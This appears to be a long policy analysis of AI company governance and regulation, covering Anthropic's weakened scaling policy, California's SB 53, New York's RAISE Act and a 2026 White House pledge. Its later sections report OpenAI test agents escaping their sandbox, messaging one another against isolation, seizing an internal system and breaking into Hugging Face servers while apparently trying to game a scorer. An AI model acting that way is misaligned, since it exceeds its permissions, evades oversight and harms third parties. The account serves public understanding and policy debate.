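Many people in the industry drew a different lesson from November 2023 than Toner and McCauley did. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. On this view, a few inexperienced directors with unusual beliefs nearly destroyed a successful company. The remedy would be a more conventional board, and the episode would be weak evidence about whether AI companies can regulate themselves.

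Shear said that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and the law firm's review agreed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The 2024 restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company.

But honesty and safety are not as separate as this reading suggests. Several of the alleged deceptions concerned safety reviews, and directors cannot supervise safety if they cannot believe what managers tell them about those reviews. Staff and Microsoft also had the power to reverse the decision, whatever mistakes the directors made. If wiser directors had prepared better and explained more, their decision might have stood, but they would still have risked the company by making it.

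Legislators barely regulated boards. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets rules for who may sit on an AI company's board or who can dismiss its chief executive. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance, and the EU's voluntary code of practice suggests that a board committee or independent body oversee severe risks. The companies' pledge of September 2026, covered in a later section, also includes a board committee. The conditions placed on OpenAI bind no other company, and they were possible only because OpenAI started as a charity. Attorneys general have no such power over a company that was commercial from the start.

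Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, chose a different governance structure. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can appoint some of the company's directors. Those directors have never tried to dismiss the chief executive, so nobody knows whether staff and investors would let them.

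## Company safety policies that became law and were then weakened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023, has influenced other companies more than its trust has. Competitors wrote similar policies, and California and New York then passed laws that require large developers to publish and follow such a framework. In February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic removed the central promise from its policy. The law did not prevent this because it lets companies rewrite their own standards.

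### From one company's policy to common practice

Anthropic's policy consisted of "if-then" promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If those safeguards were not ready, it would pause. This let Anthropic commit to precautions against dangers that did not yet exist, without having to implement them until the dangers arose.

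Anthropic (2026) explained that it had also hoped other companies would copy the policy and that governments would eventually draw on it when writing laws. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the month sixteen companies promised in Seoul to write their own. To meet the policy's third safety level, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, it built programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous material.

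Anthropic loosened some details of its policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. It gave a reason for this change too, but both changes made the policy easier to keep.

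### How a veto shaped California's law

California's first bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was much more demanding than the law the state eventually passed. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and set up a state board to oversee developers. The Los Angeles Times reported that the attorney general could have held developers liable for harm. Zvi nevertheless thought the bill mostly told companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it, which suggests that legislators were borrowing from the companies' frameworks within months of the first framework appearing.

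Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence and asked a group of experts to advise on them.

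*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions that June. It recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which the state would draw on companies' expertise, since they know most about their own models, but make them disclose more and let outsiders check their claims. Three weeks later, Wiener added duties on safety frameworks to SB 53, which had previously covered whistleblowers and a public computing centre. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

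SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no compulsory audits or shutdown mechanism, no oversight board, and no new liability for harm. It also does not address the danger from small models, which Newsom had emphasised, because it still applies only to models that take an enormous amount of computing power to train. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The lighter burden on companies therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than the danger from small models, though by then he also had the expert advice he had asked for.

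Lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 further before it passed, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. For example, an earlier version let the attorney general update which developers the bill covered, a clause its supporters had praised. The final law only requires a state department to recommend such updates to the legislature.

### What developers now have to do

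The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages models used only internally. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

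New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). This version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amendments of March 2026 replaced much of the text with language from California's law, which has no such ban. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

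New York did keep some stricter features. Developers have less time to report incidents, and the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has since enacted a similar law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

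Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties on the most powerful models are mandatory, and the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level.

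| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office |
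| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

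California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, with most categories requiring death, injury or a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law therefore did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that Wiener has called the narrowing of the law a mistake.

### Whether broken promises led to these laws

In California, lawmakers mostly used the companies' promises as a template. When Senator Wiener added the framework duties to SB 53, the announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, stated that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field" and praised several developers' safety practices as industry-leading. The advocacy groups sponsoring the bill told legislators that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to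 what companies are already voluntarily doing". This was a good way to make the bill easy to vote for, but the argument depended on companies mostly keeping their promises.

The law comes closest to a complaint in its finding that not all developers' reporting is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The legislature may have been thinking of companies like xAI, which had missed its own deadline for a framework a few months earlier. But the finding doesn't mention any company or broken commitment, and it applies equally well to a developer that had never promised anything.

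In his 2024 statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He was drawing on the record of industries in general. He called the AI companies' own commitments "admirable" in the same statement, and he had introduced SB 1047 before the Seoul summit and most of the known breaches.

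The experts were cautious too. Bommasani and colleagues described how tobacco and oil companies had misrepresented what they knew, but stressed that they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. They wrote that "only time will bear out" whether the safety frameworks would lead to real accountability. They also quoted the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as evidence that AI was getting better at cyberattacks, but did not mention in that passage that Google had published the card three weeks after releasing the model.

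Breaches of company policies explain the European rules even less. EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when Anthropic's policy was three months old, and the Act called for a code of practice. New York's law adds little independent evidence, because much of its final text came from California's law.

If AI companies had kept every promise, these laws would probably look much the same. The outcome is less certain if the companies had never written frameworks, but California might have had no law at all, because its governor had already rejected a stricter bill. Gallagher argues that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. This fits Dana and Nadler's finding that corporate promises can increase support for laws that make everyone adopt the same practice. Gallagher's argument also explains why the laws have the same main weakness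 as the promises, which is that the company decides what is safe enough.

### What Anthropic removed and added

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved its most demanding future security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into the recommendations.

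Anthropic also added several things:

- **Risk reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish an assessment of the risks from its public models and its most dangerous internal ones, and explain why it is going ahead with them.
- **A safety roadmap.** This lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on, but it does not treat them as firm commitments.
- **Outside review.** Independent experts must review a risk report if it covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and if the public version leaves out important information.

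Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it said its thresholds had proved unclear. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, Anthropic blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which the US government had done little about safety. Third, it argued that no company could provide some of the higher safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

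These reasons make a good case against promising particular safeguards years in advance, but a weaker one against promising to pause, because a company can pause without clear test results, government help or perfect security. Anthropic's argument against promising to pause is that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether the change was justified depends mostly on whether this is true. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

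The timing is somewhat suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced this threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation, which might soon have applied. Anthropic was not hiding the problem, since it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

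In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They had never thought a pause likely, partly because an "escape clause" already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor did not match them. They thought it better to change the policy openly than to keep the pledge and rely on that clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to play down the extra risk its models created. They also valued the new reports, especially on internal models.

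They also worried that a company that releases a model without adequate safeguards suffers less damage to its reputation if it never promised to wait. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release will attract less attention. They feared that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. And if the problem really is competition, they thought Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

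Some later revisions strengthened oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The company also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though this did not commit it to pausing.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Other frameworks had made a company's safeguards depend on its rivals before version 3.0 did. Anthropic's original policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to any competitor that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added its own clause in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April.

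| Framework | When the clause applies | Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | It must press the US government to regulate the risk |
| Google DeepMind, from February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google may not adopt some of its own | The clause sets no test for deciding this |
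| OpenAI, from April 2025 | A rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires | It must confirm the facts, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | All leading rivals have strong safeguards, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Anthropic must delay its most capable models until its own safeguards are strong enough | It needs strong evidence about its rivals |

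OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because the company must announce that it is using the clause and share information to show that it is still more careful than its rival. Google's clause is the hardest to violate because it doesn't specify which protections depend on other companies or how many of those companies must act.

Under Anthropic's old clause, as Williams and Freund point out, the company started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. Under the new clause, it starts with weaker safeguards and has to strengthen them if others do, or if it is clearly ahead. Suppose two equally advanced companies both adopt the new clause. If both already have strong safeguards, each has to keep them. But if both have weak safeguards, neither has to strengthen them first, and both can wait indefinitely. Under the old clause, two companies that started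 with strong safeguards had to keep them until one of them weakened its own.

A single careless competitor can also release everyone else from the commitment, because the clause requires every company with a comparable model to have strong safeguards. A law that bound all these companies would solve this problem only if it set a minimum standard.

### When a company lowers its own standard

SB 53 sets no such minimum, and it treats breaking a promise very differently from weakening it. Suppose a company's framework promises outside testing before every release, and the company wants to release a model without that testing.

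- If it simply skips the testing, it has failed to follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.
- If it deletes the promise first, it can legally release the model. It has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.
- If it deletes the promise but tells the public that it still does the testing, it risks a penalty for making a false statement.

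The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explained the change publicly. California's law keeps that freedom but makes the explanation compulsory. The attorney general can act if a company gives no justification, but the law sets no standard for judging whether the justification is a good one.

Anthropic's pause pledge may have had even less legal protection than this. Gallagher reports that Anthropic satisfies SB 53 with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, released shortly before the law came into force. The framework is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. On Gallagher's account, the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could drop the pause without changing the framework it was legally required to follow. Anthropic says it uses separate documents because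 its policy focuses on the risks it considers most important and because legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from its own. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still appears to cover what Anthropic says about either document.

A publish-and-follow law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, since the attorney general can enforce every promise they add to the legal document. Google similarly withdrew from the EU disinformation code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained legal force. The $1 million penalty is also small. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion, a rate at which it would earn $1 million in less than half an hour.

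Defenders of SB 53 reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for them to try. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later, better laws. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents. On this view, a company that publicly lowers its standard at least shows legislators that voluntary restraint is failing, though SB 53 doesn't require anyone to respond.

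The other two sets of rules offer more protection against weakening. New York's regulators may be able to use their rule-making powers to require more in a framework than a company would choose to include. In Europe, signatories of the code must still refuse to proceed if a model's risk is unacceptable, regardless of their voluntary policies. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk but have to defend them to the AI Office. A company can leave the code but would then have to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

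### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, The Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53, in a complaint about OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied because, in its view, the model could not work on its own for long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release, as Nolan reported.

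OpenAI clarified its framework in the safety report it published with the model. If a company can decide what its framework means in such a report, it can in effect weaken the framework without following the procedure for changing it. SB 53 has an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework required, not just whether OpenAI's reading was sincere.

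No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. But the California attorney general's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 and served a subpoena in September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An actual attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models prompted that investigation.

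## The AI incidents of 2026 and the new White House pledge

The Hugging Face attack that led California to investigate OpenAI was the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The attack did limited direct harm. Over the next ten weeks, members of Congress introduced bills, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, and six companies signed a new voluntary pledge at the White House. By early December, Congress had passed no law.

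### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software so that it knows what safeguards they need. In these tests, an agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) tries to break into a program. It works in a "sandbox", an isolated computer meant to keep it away from other systems. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI runs them without some of the safeguards its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the attack. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

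METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. From 11 to 13 July they ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not built that check, so the attack did not help them.

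OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July.** After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It repaired the system and resumed testing two days later.
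- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
- **19 to 21 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility.

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It said the leaders who dealt with the outage had not understood the significance of the message board.

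A later New York Times report, published on 29 September and drawing on company emails, was more critical. According to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the attack, and the company ignored them. Executives wanted faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is right, managers had heard the concerns and put speed first, which is worse than overlooking an alert.

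The attack became public quickly because it had a victim. The agents' escapes in May and June did not come out until August, when OpenAI staff described them at a security conference. Outsiders normally can't see what happens in a company's internal tests, and even METR saw only part of it. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and excluded its own response from the inquiry. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR wrote that the report disclosed any removals important to its conclusions. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but it admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some editing decisions. The independent evidence is therefore much better on the agents' actions than on the managers'.

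### Whether OpenAI broke a promise

The attack was clearly a failure, but it's much less clear that OpenAI broke its voluntary commitments. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would test its models for cyber risks, and it was doing so when it lost control of them. The commitments also focus on what a company does before it releases a model, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, which was for internal research only. Europe's rules may not cover that model either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

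The promise OpenAI is most likely to have broken is its safety framework's commitment to halt development at the Critical level, which critics thought the attacking models had reached. On 18 August, OpenAI said that Astra, an upcoming system, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The statement did not refer to the model that had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of training aimed at release and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also stopped many research projects until they could meet a stricter security standard.

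With Astra, OpenAI did something close to what it had promised, somewhat to its own disadvantage. If the other model was already Critical during training, OpenAI had broken the same promise a few months earlier, but it is hard for outsiders to determine whether it was. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The new version may well be stricter, but once it takes effect, the old definition of Critical will matter only for judging OpenAI's past conduct.

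The attack therefore looks more like an accident than a broken promise. It exposed a gap in the promises, because the companies had mostly committed to taking precautions before they released a model, and an unreleased model caused the damage.

OpenAI responded with more promises. CyberScoop reports that monitoring will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that work will stop automatically if nobody resolves it. OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products would have caught much of the behaviour, but it also called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and its main message was that the next incident could be a disaster. Axios reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, which made it hard to dismiss the attack as one company's carelessness.

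### From the first bills to the call for a slowdown

On 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up testing of advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Warner can't have written his bill in response to an admission made the same day, but the attack gave him a better audience for a plan he already had. The bill was part of a broad programme that also dealt with infrastructure, competition and jobs, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026).

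In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details. The White House meanwhile met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would treat the most advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the resulting rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers.

Pressure grew in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of advanced AI. He thought rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk agreed an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

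Their agreement was broad but committed them to little. Amodei's one concrete promise was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, whether or not its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The slowdown itself depended on coordination between companies and help from governments, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei warned that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese companies allowed.

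David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that would serve the companies' own interests. The dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a sincere company could fail it if it believed, as Anthropic had argued in February, that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals.

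The companies also had a political reason to speak up. When Berkowitz wrote, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were pressing Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

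Some companies went further and supported legislation. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI on 15 September backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before release. Those talks had begun with an essay Hassabis published in July, so the events of September did not cause them.

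### The pledge of 29 September

On 29 September President Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which has four parts:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company adopts controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. **Internal monitoring.** Staff responsible for oversight get enough power to stop models from hacking into systems.
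3. **Independent audits.** Outsiders assess the controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board reviews reports on how well the controls work.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the agreement leaves room for later federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta likewise told reporters that the agreement was "a start".

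The White House announced no means of enforcing the pledge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When asked about outside oversight, he said it would not be easy because models were so complex. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse, but did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

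Trump accepted the AI companies' promise while making clear that he still opposed federal legislation. This removed most of the federal threat that might have made the companies keep their promise. Speaker Johnson said that fast-moving technology and "elusive" consensus had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. In the German hate speech case, by contrast, the minister who accepted the companies' promise also threatened them with a law if they broke it.

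### The arguments over the pledge

Londono (2026) defends the pledge in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He sees the pledge as the beginning of a self-regulatory standard for advanced AI and "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing the technology unanswered.

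This view has some merit. The pledge fits the July failure better than the 2023 commitments did, because it addresses models that break into other systems. It also adds audits, whereas nobody was responsible for checking the earlier promises. All six companies accepted the same terms, so none needs to worry that its precautions will help a rival that promised nothing. Companies can also fix a badly designed voluntary standard within weeks, while Congress would probably take years to correct a law.

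Critics objected mainly to the lack of enforcement. One critic's description of letting the industry police itself became the title of Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. On this view, the pledge does not address the competitive pressure behind the problem. If executives at OpenAI rushed their tests because they were afraid of falling behind, signing the pledge will not remove that fear.

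Audits may not help much either. Two weeks before the pledge, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wanted measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders when a model fails, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without these, she said, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". Outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no discernible effect on pollution, which supports her view.

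The promise of a board committee adds least at OpenAI, where it seems most needed, because OpenAI already had a safety committee that could halt a release. That committee did not prevent the attack, which involved no release. Overall, the critics have the better case. The pledge describes sensible precautions, but Wall Street's derivatives dealers also offered controls and outside auditors in 1995, and nobody could make them do more when those measures proved inadequate.

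### Binding rules in early December

Calls for a law continued after the pledge. In November Amodei proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

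Sacks also called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Leading companies can gain from expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or from a waiting period that makes it harder to catch up. But a company that only wanted protection from competitors would hardly ask for the government to have the power to stop the company's own training. Whether Sacks is right depends on details such as which developers the law would cover, so his charge is a better reason to examine those details than to reject every law that a company supports.

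Congress had three major proposals before it on 4 December, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised version.
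- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

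All three go well beyond SB 53. But if the president vetoed one, its supporters would need two thirds of both houses to override him. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will also lapse, and its sponsors will have to start over.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, though others in Washington have repeatedly tried to. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Duball reports that states have kept legislating, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. After the attack, OpenAI even asked California to strengthen SB 53. If the federal government overrode state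 laws without setting its own standard, it would remove the only American laws that require these companies to follow their own safety frameworks.

Two lawsuits rely on existing laws. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball, citing Wired, reports that the suit alleges a violation of California's computer crime law. The plaintiffs also invoke SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If a court accepts this argument, SB 53 will have helped create liability for an incident that its own reporting rules missed.

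California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Its claims of unfair competition and public nuisance don't depend on OpenAI having broken a particular safety promise. But evidence about the promises, such as the missed signals and the reported emails, may help show that the company could have foreseen the danger.

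### One promise after another, with enforcement in the states

In Washington, the incidents have so far led to a new pledge. Five of its six signatories were already bound by the White House commitments of 2023, which still stood. More pledges followed, and on 4 December LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had signed ten principles for responsible AI, after talks that began with a meeting hosted by King Charles.

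But two months after the pledge, Congress had unusually strong proposals before it, and the head of one signatory was asking for compulsory rules. This was despite research on voluntary programmes, which suggests that a loose pledge signed by most of an industry's leaders should reduce demand for a law. The pledge was more useful to the administration, which already opposed legislation and could point to the pledge as an alternative.

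The attack on Hugging Face probably influenced what people proposed, since the pledge's wording on hacking and the SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions both closely match what happened. The demand for rules is harder to trace to one event, because the Anthropic researcher's resignation, the disclosures by other companies and the coming elections all contributed. Whether OpenAI had kept its promises played a small part in the debate, as legislators and executives mostly argued about how dangerous the agents were.

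It is too early to say whether the pledge has only delayed a law. Culpepper predicted in April that a large AI failure would bring major regulation, and less than five months have passed since this failure. Dodd-Frank took 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, even with a president who wanted it. Supporters of the AI bills have drafts ready, as the supporters of Dodd-Frank did in April 2010, but the main obstacle is that the president opposes a law, and another embarrassing hearing might not change his mind.

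For now, any enforcement will come from California and the courts. Both already worry the companies. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the documents for its planned IPO, according to a Reuters report that Duball cites. A court victory for California could make other developers contain their models more carefully, even without a new law. But a court will need years to decide what OpenAI should have done in July 2026, and by then the companies will be testing much more capable agents.
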